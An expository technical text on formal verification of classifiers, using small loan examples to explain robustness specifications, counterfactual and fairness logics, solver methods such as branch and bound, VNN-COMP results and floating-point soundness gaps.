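# Formal logics for robustness, counterfactual explanations and group fairness in classifiers

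## Classifiers, formulas and what it means to check one

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of finitely many classes. For example, it may assign a photograph to the class "cat" or a loan application to the class "accept". Many classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers what the network will do on an input outside the set. With formal logic, we can state exactly what a classifier should do. A specification is a formula that a classifier either satisfies or violates. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a given classifier satisfies a specification or to find a counterexample, which is an input (or several inputs together) that violates it.

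Specifications cover only part of what people want from a classifier. One can prove that a program computes factorials because the factorial has a mathematical definition, but a cat has no such definition. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, therefore uses properties that a good classifier should have however "cat" is defined. For example, making a picture slightly brighter should not change its class. Albarghouthi considers choosing such properties harder than checking them.

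### Two classifiers small enough to check by hand

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, work with a loan example that has four yes/no features: male, center (the applicant lives in the city center), employed and owner (the applicant owns property). The classifier, LOAN RULE from here on, accepts exactly when

employed ∧ (male ∨ owner)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Four yes/no features make sixteen possible applicants, and the rule accepts six of them. Alice is employed and lives in the center, but she is neither male nor an owner, so the rule rejects her.

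Most classifiers compute numbers, called scores, before they assign a class. A score becomes a yes/no decision once someone picks a threshold, often 0.5, as *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* describes. With more than two classes, a neural network usually computes one score per class and chooses the class with the largest score.

The second example, SMALL NETWORK, is a classifier of this sort. It belongs to the family of ReLU networks, which alternate two operations: adding up inputs with fixed weights and a constant, and applying the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. SMALL NETWORK takes an income x1 and a repayment history x2, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes

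h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
z = h1 − h2

It accepts when the score z is at least 0.2.

The formulas hide a simple rule, which comes out on splitting the inputs according to whether each ReLU is active. If x1 + x2 ≤ 1, then h1 = 0, so z cannot be positive and the network rejects. Suppose next that x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2. Then h2 = 0 and z = x1 + x2 − 1, which reaches 0.2 exactly when x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2; since x2 is the larger of the two numbers, it must then be at least 0.6. That leaves x1 + x2 > 1 with x1 > x2. Here x1 cancels and z = 2·x2 − 1, which reaches 0.2 exactly when x2 ≥ 0.6, and the sum then exceeds 1.2 because x1 is larger still. So in every case SMALL NETWORK accepts exactly when

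x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2 and x2 ≥ 0.6.

Within each case, the score is a linear function of the inputs. All ReLU networks work this way but with far more cases, which causes much of the difficulty of verifying them.

A network can satisfy a specification about the class but violate a similar one about the score. When the income of an applicant with x2 = 0.3 rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the score falls from 0 to −0.4, so "the score never falls as income rises" is false of this network. But "no applicant loses an acceptance by earning more" is true, because raising x1 cannot break either of the two conditions above.

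### Distances between inputs

Several of the requirements to come speak of inputs that are close to each other, and closeness has more than one definition. The L1 distance (also called Manhattan distance) adds up the differences in all features. The L∞ distance takes only the largest single difference. A cruder measure counts the features that differ and ignores by how much. These can disagree about which of two inputs is nearer, as two moves from the applicant (0.5, 0.5) show:

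| New input | L1 | L∞ | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |

SMALL NETWORK rejects the original applicant and accepts both new ones. Which of the two changes is smaller depends on the measure, and under L1 they are equal.

Researchers have not settled on one distance measure. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes some methods that change as few features as possible and others that allow many changes as long as the overall shift stays small, while *GeCo* (2021) uses a weighted combination of all three measures. Yes/no features leave little choice. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the L1 distance equals the number of changed features, which is the measure Liu and Lorini use, and L∞ is useless because it puts any two different applicants at distance 1.

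### From "for all" to a search

Nearly every specification contains a quantifier, either "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃). The typical form, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give as the standard verification problem, is

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

Here f is the network, P is a condition on the input and Q a condition on the output. One cannot try every x when there are infinitely many. But a "for all" statement is true exactly when it has no exception:

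∀x: P(x) is equivalent to ¬∃x: ¬P(x)

with ¬ for "not". An exception to the typical form is an x that meets the input condition and fails the output condition, P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x)). So a verifier can look for one such x, and if it can show that none exists, it has proved the original statement.

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true, and valid if every assignment does. A formula is therefore valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. "If accept then employed" is not valid by itself, since logic alone does not rule out lending to the unemployed. It becomes valid once the definition of LOAN RULE is added as an assumption. A verifier treats a network the same way, by including in the formula the equations that tie outputs to inputs.

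Take the specification "SMALL NETWORK rejects everyone with x2 < 0.6". The query, meaning the question that goes to the solver, is whether some x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 satisfy

x2 < 0.6 ∧ z ≥ 0.2

The case analysis above rules this out, so the query is unsatisfiable and the specification holds. The specification "SMALL NETWORK accepts everyone with x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2" fails. Its query is x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2 ∧ z < 0.2, and the applicant (0.9, 0.4) is a counterexample because it satisfies the query with z = −0.2.

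This reversal confuses people, because "satisfiable" means that the property fails. At VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, the specification files define counterexamples, and a tool proves a property by showing that its file is unsatisfiable (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The files are written in VNN-LIB, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the language's current version. VNN-LIB assertions contain no quantifiers. The solver adds a single "there exists" in front, so anyone who starts from a "for all" statement has to negate it before writing the file.

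Some requirements need more than one quantifier, and the order of the quantifiers matters. For every applicant there is some set of features whose reversal would flip LOAN RULE's decision (for Alice, gender alone is enough), but no single set works for every applicant. Reversing a fixed set of features pairs off the sixteen applicants. For that set to work for everyone, each pair would need one acceptance and one rejection, but the decisions split six to ten. A formula's quantifier prefix, the sequence of quantifiers at its front, strongly affects how hard the formula is to check.

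### Possible worlds

Some of the logics in this field replace the visible quantifiers ∀ and ∃ with modal operators, which formalise words such as "necessarily" and "possibly". In the simplest reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*, "necessarily A" (□A) is true when A holds in all possible worlds, and "possibly A" (◇A) is true when A holds in at least one. Other systems narrow the range. In a logic of time, for example, the worlds are moments, and □ covers only the moments after the present one. The operators are thus what the encyclopedia's *Modern Origins of Modal Logic* calls restricted quantifiers, and what they quantify over depends on what counts as a world.

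For a classifier, a world can be an input. This is the choice in Liu and Lorini's Binary input Classifier Logic (BCL). Its operator [X] means "at every input that agrees with the present one on the features in X", and ⟨X⟩ means "at some such input". Two formulas are then true at Alice's world:

[male, owner] reject
⟨center, employed, owner⟩ accept

The rule rejects her whatever else changes, as long as her gender and lack of property stay the same. It accepts at least one input that differs from hers only in gender. Ordinary quantifiers can express both statements, but at greater length. The modal notation suits the purpose because it is always about a particular applicant and what could have been different for them.

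A world can also be a whole dataset, as in Kawamoto's *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020). In its statistical epistemic logic (StatEL), a formula can state, for example, that a classifier errs on at most 5% of the data. Such a formula has no truth value at a single input, such as Alice, because error rates are defined over datasets. The same classifier can satisfy such a formula at one dataset and violate it at another. For example, LOAN RULE accepts men and women at the same rate if all the applicants in a dataset are employed owners. If the dataset contains only Alice and a man who shares her other features, it accepts the man and rejects Alice.

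### Testing, verifying, monitoring

Testing a classifier means running it on chosen inputs and looking at the results. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that tests can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. He allowed an exception, described in the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, for functions with finitely many inputs, where trying every input is a proof. Sixteen runs are therefore enough to answer any question about how LOAN RULE treats its applicants. But trying every input quickly becomes impractical as inputs get larger. An image of 28 by 28 pixels, tiny by today's standards, has 2^784 possible versions even if every pixel is only black or white.

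Kawamoto evaluates a formula at a dataset, which is also a form of testing. When the dataset is finite, checking the simpler formulas takes time proportional to the size of the dataset. The result holds for that dataset but may not hold for the population the data came from.

Verification aims to cover all inputs, including those nobody has tried. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples genuine, and as complete if it reaches a proof or a counterexample for every network in finite time. Logicians also use these words for systems of axioms, where sound means that everything provable is valid and complete means that everything valid is provable. A verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose it bounds h1 and h2 separately for applicants with x2 < 0.6. It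 finds that h1 is below 0.6 and h2 is at least 0, but these bounds only show that z is below 0.6. The verifier therefore cannot rule out an acceptance and has to answer "unknown", although the specification is true.

An "unknown" is much less harmful than a false proof, and VNN-COMP scores tools accordingly. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to justify its answer, because a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it.

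Even that check can go wrong, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. In exact arithmetic, SMALL NETWORK accepts the applicant (0.6, 0.6), with z equal to 0.2. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 comes out as 0.19999999999999996, and the program rejects the applicant. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this difference by building networks that detect the order and precision of the operations in the environment where they run and behave accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Under the competition's 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, but if the recomputed output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points and the result does not count against a rival's proof. A proof about a network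 therefore applies, strictly, only to an idealised version of it, unless the verifier also models the rounding. The hand calculations with SMALL NETWORK use exact arithmetic.

The other limit on verification is size. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that verification gives guarantees that testing cannot, but names scalability as its serious weakness. Monitoring checks only the decisions that a deployed classifier actually makes, so it gives no guarantee about all inputs. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built monitors that store past decisions and raise an alarm when two similar inputs have received dissimilar outputs. Because these monitors do not examine the classifier's internals, they could handle networks with more than 350 million parameters. If Alice applies to LOAN RULE, and later a man who otherwise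 matches her applies, a monitor that counts the two as similar will flag the pair. One such pair is enough to refute the claim that the rule treats similar applicants alike. If no such man ever applies, the monitor will not detect that the rule would treat him differently.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) gives a separate reason to monitor fairness after deployment. It argues that fairness is often not static, so an earlier proof may not cover what happens later.

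### Four kinds of requirement

SMALL NETWORK accepts the applicant (0.8, 0.7). To be locally robust around this applicant, it must also accept everyone whose income and repayment history are each within 0.05 of those values.

Some requirements relate a classifier's outputs on several inputs. For example, LOAN RULE should give the same decision to any two applicants who differ only in gender.

A counterfactual explanation of Alice's rejection must give a smallest change to her features that would make LOAN RULE accept her, such as owning property.

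Group fairness requires LOAN RULE to accept women and men at the same or nearly the same rate within a given set of applicants.

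## Local robustness around one input

A classifier C is locally robust around an input x0 if every input within a distance ε of x0 receives the same class as x0:

∀x: |x − x0| ≤ ε ⇒ C(x) = C(x0)

The input x0, the radius ε and the distance measure are fixed beforehand, so x is the only variable. The set of inputs within distance ε of x0 is called an ε-ball, although under the L∞ distance it is a box.

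Cordeiro and colleagues trace interest in this property to the discovery by Christian Szegedy and others that even very accurate image classifiers can change their decision when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. They add that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the quantifier in the property ranges over inputs that are not in the data.

SMALL NETWORK gives the applicant (0.8, 0.7) the score z = 0.4, since h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.1. It accepts exactly when x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2 and x2 ≥ 0.6. The repayment history x2 reaches 0.6 after falling by 0.1, while the sum reaches 1.2 when both features fall by 0.15. Under L∞, the network is therefore robust around this applicant up to ε = 0.1 and no further. Real networks have no such simple rule, but here the known answer lets us judge the methods below.

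### Formulas that are easy to confuse with it

Several other requirements are also called robustness. In this table, f is the score or scores the network computes, and each condition must hold for every x in the ball.

| Requirement | Condition on x |
|---|---|
| Local robustness | C(x) = C(x0) |
| Agreement with the true label y | C(x) = y |
| Bounded score change | f(x) differs from f(x0) by at most δ |
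| Lipschitz bound | f(x) differs from f(x0) by at most L times the distance from x0 to x |
| Margin | the score of class C(x0) beats every other score by at least m |
| Targeted robustness | C(x) ≠ t |

**True label.** The true-label version requires every input in the ball to receive the true label of x0. Because the ball contains x0, this is equivalent to local robustness plus a correct decision at x0. Suppose the applicant (0.8, 0.7) later defaulted, so "reject" was the right answer. SMALL NETWORK is still locally robust around this applicant at ε = 0.05, but it violates the true-label version at distance zero. Image-classification studies often report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a tool has proved the true-label version. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, because every classifier is robust at distance zero, as the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points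 out.

**Bounded score change.** A bound on how much the score changes neither implies local robustness nor follows from it. SMALL NETWORK accepts the applicant (0.8, 0.61) with z = 0.22. Within ε = 0.02 the score moves by at most 0.04, but the network rejects (0.8, 0.59), which scores 0.18. Conversely, the network rejects everyone within 0.1 of the applicant (0.7, 0.3), but the score drops from −0.4 to −0.6 at (0.8, 0.2), so a bound of δ = 0.1 fails even though the class never changes. A score bound guarantees that the class stays the same when the score of x0 is far enough from the threshold. The applicant (0.8, 0.7) scores 0.2 above the threshold, so proving that the score moves by at most 0.2 also proves that the network still accepts.

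**Lipschitz bound.** This condition limits the change in score to at most L times the change in the input. It implies a score bound with δ = L·ε, but the converse fails. For example, a score that jumps by 0.1 within a distance of 0.01 and then stays flat satisfies the score bound δ = 0.2 at ε = 0.1, but violates the Lipschitz bound with L = 2. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) uses a fixed score bound around each training point and notes that any counterexample to it also violates the corresponding Lipschitz bound, but not the other way around.

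The Lipschitz bound in the table is also weaker than Lipschitz continuity because it compares inputs only with x0, not with each other. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates the difference with a function that equals x at rational numbers and 0 at irrational ones. The function satisfies the bound around x0 = 0 with L = 1 for every ε, but it is discontinuous everywhere else.

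A known Lipschitz constant gives a robust distance without any search. The score of SMALL NETWORK changes by at most twice the L∞ distance moved. The score of applicant (0.8, 0.7) is 0.2 above the threshold, so no rejection can occur within 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, which is the exact robust distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* calls such a radius a certificate. A good constant is hard to find. Bounding h1 and h2 separately gives a slope of 2 for each, so L = 4 for their difference and the certificate shrinks to 0.05.

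**Margin.** A positive margin implies local robustness. In SMALL NETWORK, which compares a single score z with the threshold 0.2, a margin of m requires z ≥ 0.2 + m. The lowest score in the box around (0.8, 0.7) is 0.4 − 2ε, at least for small ε, so a margin of 0.05 reduces the robust distance from 0.1 to 0.075. Requiring a minimum probability for the class predicted at the original input is a similar condition, but it guarantees robustness only if the minimum is above one half. With a minimum of 0.4, a network that assigns probabilities of 0.42, 0.5 and 0.08 to three classes meets the requirement for the first class but chooses the second.

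Targeted robustness ("never class t") is the same as local robustness when there are only two classes and t is the one other than C(x0). With more classes it is weaker, since a classifier that sometimes mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign may still never mistake it for a speed limit sign. Local robustness holds exactly when targeted robustness holds for every class other than C(x0). A VNN-COMP robustness file therefore describes a counterexample as an input in the box for which any of the other classes wins. The same output condition is also used without a ball around a particular input. For the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Cordeiro and colleagues cite the requirement that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

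Ties between scores complicate every version that mentions a class. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) requires the winning score to be strictly larger than the others, so a tie is a violation. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* also defines an "arbitrary" version, under which a tied input may count as either class. A network whose weights are all zero gives every class a score of 0 on every input, so it is robust nowhere under the strict definition and everywhere under the arbitrary one.

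For SMALL NETWORK the choice matters only at ε = 0.1. The applicant (0.8, 0.6) scores exactly 0.2 and the rule accepts at 0.2 or more, so the specification holds. It would fail if acceptance required a score above 0.2. The correct query for a counterexample is z < 0.2, but a tool that handles only "less than or equal" will search for z ≤ 0.2 and return (0.8, 0.6) as a false alarm. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate, a new entrant in 2026, could not yet read strict inequalities.

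### A comparison on trained networks

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four of these definitions in theory and in experiments. They illustrate the mismatch between scores and classes with a blurred handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a little noise raises the confidence to 91%, the class stays the same and local robustness is still satisfied, although the jump is suspicious. If noise lowers the confidence to 49%, the class changes even though the two-point drop is harmless. On a clear image, where the network starts at 85%, the two definitions agree, since a fall to 83% satisfies both and a fall to 45% violates both.

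For the experiments they trained small networks on photographs of clothing and of traffic signs. One network received ordinary training. For each of the others, they added a penalty for violating one of the definitions. They then ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images per dataset, with ε = 0.1 in L∞ distance. These are the shares of clothing images for which each property held:

| Network trained for | True label everywhere | Bounded score change | Lipschitz bound |
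|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| High probability of the true class | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Bounded score change | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% |
| Lipschitz bound | 34.0% | 100% | 0% |

Training for the Lipschitz bound helped most with the weaker properties but never achieved the bound. The traffic-sign networks followed the same pattern, with 4.5%, 97% and 0% in the last row. Casadio and colleagues conclude that engineers should train for a stronger property than the one they want to verify.

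The parameters exaggerate the contrast between the last two columns. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the Lipschitz bound implies a score change of at most 1, so the experiment's score bound of δ = 10 was ten times looser. In the last row, the network's scores stayed within the bound around every image, but it kept the true label in only a third of the cases, which confirms that bounding the scores does not guarantee that the class stays the same.

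When Casadio and colleagues sampled inputs at random from the balls, the score bound held for 100% of the samples and the minimum probability for more than 98%. Violations exist in these high-dimensional balls but are so rare that random samples hardly ever hit them. Attack programs search for violations deliberately. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's error and moves it back into the ball whenever it leaves.

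Casadio and colleagues advise against the class-based definitions where possible, because these can contradict each other near a boundary between classes. Suppose a dataset contains the applicant (0.8, 0.62) with the label "accept" and (0.8, 0.58) with the label "reject". At ε = 0.05 the two balls overlap, so any classifier that labels both applicants correctly must violate local robustness around at least one of them. Score bounds avoid this contradiction, but someone must decide how large a change in score is acceptable, and few people could justify a value for L on images. Casadio and colleagues rate the class-based definition the easiest to interpret and the Lipschitz bound the hardest. The decision matters most to a bank or its customers, which is a good reason to keep the class-based definition and pick inputs that lie well inside one class.

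### How a solver decides the question

To decide local robustness of SMALL NETWORK around (0.8, 0.7) at ε = 0.09, a verifier negates the formula and searches for an input in the box that the network rejects:

0.71 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.89
0.61 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.79
t1 = x1 + x2 − 1, h1 = ReLU(t1)
t2 = x1 − x2, h2 = ReLU(t2)
z = h1 − h2
z < 0.2

Everything here is linear except the two ReLU equations, and computers solve systems of linear equations and inequalities quickly. Each equation h = ReLU(t) stands for a choice between two linear cases:

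(t ≥ 0 ∧ h = t) ∨ (t ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0)

Once a solver picks one case for every ReLU, a linear problem remains. The solver could go through every combination of cases. SMALL NETWORK has only four, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number. Practical tools therefore try to rule out most combinations without checking them individually.

**Interval bounds.** The way to prove robustness with the least computation is to calculate a range for each quantity in turn. At ε = 0.04, x1 lies between 0.76 and 0.84 and x2 between 0.66 and 0.74, so t1 lies between 0.42 and 0.58 and t2 between 0.02 and 0.18. Both are positive, so h1 and h2 have the same ranges as t1 and t2. The score is at least 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24, which is above 0.2 and proves robustness.

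At ε = 0.09 the same calculation gives h1 ≥ 0.32 and h2 ≤ 0.28, so z ≥ 0.04. This bound is not enough to prove robustness, but it is not a counterexample either, because no applicant in the box scores 0.04. The bound on h1 uses an income of 0.71 and the bound on h2 uses an income of 0.89, and no applicant has both incomes. In this example, interval bounds give z ≥ 0.4 − 4ε, which proves robustness up to ε = 0.05, half the true distance.

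**Splitting.** At ε = 0.09, t1 is always positive but t2 ranges from −0.08 to 0.28, so the bounds leave only the case of h2 undecided. The solver tries both:

- If x1 ≤ x2, then h2 = 0 and z = h1 ≥ 0.32.
- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2. The income cancels, and z = 2·x2 − 1 ≥ 0.22.

The score is at least 0.22 in both cases, so the network is robust. The split works only because the solver keeps h2 as the formula x1 − x2. If it kept only the range of h2, the second case would again give 0.32 − 0.28 = 0.04.

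At ε = 0.11, x2 can fall to 0.59. The applicant (0.8, 0.59) has h1 = 0.39 and h2 = 0.21, so z = 0.18. The network rejects this applicant, who is therefore a counterexample.

**Linear bounds.** Most leading tools use something tighter than intervals before they split. They enclose each undecided ReLU between straight lines. For t2 between −0.08 and 0.28, the ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two end points:

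h2 ≤ (7/9)·(t2 + 0.08)

Substituting t2 = x1 − x2 gives a lower bound on z that is linear in x1 and x2. Its smallest value lies at the corner (0.71, 0.61) of the box and equals 0.18. This is a big improvement on 0.04, but it still falls short of 0.2, so the solver has to split after all. The table gives the lower bounds on z for the three distances:

| ε | Intervals | Linear bounds | After splitting on h2 | Result |
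|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.32 | no split needed | robust |
| 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.22 | robust |
| 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18 | counterexample |

Branch and bound combines splitting and bounding. The solver splits the problem, computes a bound for each part, discards every part whose bound rules out a counterexample, and splits the rest again. For ReLU networks this eventually ends, because once the solver has fixed every ReLU, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved exactly. Instead of splitting on a ReLU, a solver can halve the range of an input, which suits networks with few inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits on inputs for small problems and on ReLUs for larger networks.

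### Three families of solvers

**SMT-based solvers** descend from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide logical formulas mixed with arithmetic. One of them, Marabou, splits on ReLUs step by step. At each step it looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints and come as close as possible to satisfying the ReLU equations. If the total violation reaches zero, it has found a counterexample. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adds clause learning. When a combination of ReLU cases turns out to be impossible, the solver records the conflict and avoids repeating it elsewhere in the search.

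Marabou can also output a proof that other software can check. In the case x1 ≥ x2 above, the proof needs to combine only three constraints. Doubling x2 ≥ 0.61 and subtracting 1 gives z ≥ 0.22, which contradicts z < 0.2. A full proof contains one contradiction like this for every case the solver closed. The organisers of VNN-COMP would like to make proofs mandatory in the long term.

**Mixed-integer solvers** replace the choice between the two cases with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If t lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then h = ReLU(t) is equivalent to

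h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ t − l·(1 − a)

These inequalities force h = t when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. General-purpose optimisation software can then search for the lowest score in the box. If the software lets a take any value between 0 and 1, it gets the earlier straight-line bound, which is again 0.18 for ε = 0.09. Tight values for l and u are very important because loose ones weaken this bound. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that better algorithms and hardware combined have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

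α,β-CROWN combines **bound propagation with branch and bound**, computing linear bounds for many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. A line that bounds a ReLU from below can have any slope between 0 and 1, and α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound. β-CROWN builds the constraints from earlier splits, such as x1 ≥ x2, into the bounds, so it doesn't need a separate call to a linear solver for each subproblem.

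Some tools combine methods from different families. α,β-CROWN switches to mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks, and Marabou computes CROWN-style bounds by default. Other tools, such as CORA and NNV, work through the network layer by layer, computing a geometric shape that encloses all possible values at each layer. No approach is best on every problem, and *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, found that the top tools complement each other. In one category of the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other could not.

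### What the tools solve and where they fail

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, whose main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of one network, one specification and a time limit. Many instances concern local robustness, but others concern properties such as the stability of controllers. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 instances (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and gave no incorrect answers in the main track, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote Vibecheck over two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University.

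SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much of this success depends on branch and bound. It runs a PGD attack, then computes linear bounds, and stops if neither gives an answer. It found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. Counterexamples are thus mostly easy to find when they exist, and the heavy computation of branch and bound goes into proofs.

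The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give results for each set of networks. These are the figures for α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
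| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

VGG16 has by far the most parameters, but some of its 18 specifications let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers are much smaller but contain operations that are much harder to bound than a ReLU. The three sets in the middle are harder than a random sample because their designers removed instances that simple linear bounds could already prove. All of these networks are very small compared with current language models.

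Even networks trained to be provably robust can exceed the tools' reach. For a new set of instances in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. For one pair of networks the timeouts obscure the comparison that the runs should have settled:

| CIFAR-10 classifier, ε = 2/255 | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
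|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The results don't show whether the standard or the wide network is more robust, because some runs timed out. The standard network looks more robust, but if the networks were robust in every run that timed out, the wide one would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

Tools in the competition have also given many wrong answers. In 2026 Agate produced 955 incorrect results, which its author attributes to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. These totals include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs.

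Every specification in the SoundnessBench test set has a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof is false. On its 50 instances in 2025, NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team designed the test. Kaulen and colleagues scored that year's competition twice, once with no tolerance for rounding in counterexamples and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Without the tolerance, the false proofs earned points because the counterexamples refuting them failed the strict check. On CIFAR-100, adding the tolerance moved NNV from first place, with 190 reported proofs, to last, because counterexamples accepted under the tolerance contradicted 19 of those proofs.

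### Why a proof can fail for the program

The organisers also found in 2025 that the same counterexample could violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another. This can happen because different hardware and optimisations change the order of operations, and in rounded arithmetic (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c).

Because of rounding, a robustness proof for SMALL NETWORK that is correct in exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs the network. In exact arithmetic, the network is robust around (0.8, 0.7) at ε = 0.1, and the lowest score in the box is exactly 0.2, at (0.8, 0.6). In 64-bit arithmetic, this score comes out just below 0.2, as it did for the applicant (0.6, 0.6), so the program rejects the applicant (0.8, 0.6) even though the proof covers that point.

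At ε = 0.09 this cannot happen, because the lowest score is 0.22 and the rounding errors are around 10⁻¹⁵ of that. A proof with a margin is therefore much safer than one without, but the margin has to exceed the largest possible rounding error, which is not always small. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the arithmetic they run on and turn a tiny rounding difference into a completely different decision.

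Rounding can also break properties that clearly hold in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x / (|x| + 1), a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, the default in the main machine-learning libraries, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

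One remedy is to verify the program itself, since software verifiers already handle rounding in ordinary C code. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading verifiers on 912 small C programs they had written, from single functions to complete networks of up to 170,000 parameters, each with a known correct verdict. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for the mathematical functions made little difference.

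The tools that currently handle millions of parameters mostly analyse an idealised network rather than the real program. Tools that do analyse the real program can rarely handle more than fragments of it. PyRAT partly closes this gap. Its developers describe its calculations as sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU rather than a GPU.

### Does a small distance mean "looks the same"?

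People care about robustness because two images that look the same to a person should receive the same class. An ε-ball captures this badly. If a drawing of a thin black line on white paper is shifted by one pixel, nobody would notice, but some pixels change from fully white to fully black, so the L∞ distance between the two drawings is 1, the maximum. Typical values of ε in the competition are 1/255 or 2/255, which is one or two brightness steps per pixel. A proof at this distance covers faint noise, but not a shift, rotation or lighting change that alters any pixel by more than ε.

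Casadio et al. and Cordeiro et al. describe the problem in terms of the data manifold, the set of inputs the network will receive in use. A specification should cover this set, but nobody has a mathematical definition of it for photographs. Small balls around the training images serve as an approximation, but they leave out most of the manifold and include inputs outside it, such as images with artificial noise.

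Robustness throughout the ball can still be defended as a minimum requirement. At 1/255 every image in the ball looks the same as the original, so a counterexample is a real mistake whatever the ball leaves out. For numerical inputs the ball can even be the right set. If a bank knows an applicant's income only to within 0.05, it has good reason to want the same decision across that range. But a violation is evidence of a fault only if the right answer is the same throughout the ball, because every classifier that uses more than one class must change its decision somewhere. For example, SMALL NETWORK is not robust around (0.8, 0.61) at ε = 0.02 simply because it has a threshold at 0.6.

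Another reply is to replace the ball. The methods above need only some region of inputs that linear inequalities can describe, and several sets of competition instances use regions with more meaning:

- MetaRoom starts from small movements of a camera in a room and records the range that each pixel covers as the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances in 2025. The movements are minute, though, around a hundredth of a millimetre.
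- A set on distribution shifts puts a second network in front of a digit classifier. This network generates slanted versions of a digit, and the ball lies in the space of its settings rather than in the space of pixels. Three tools solved all 72 instances.
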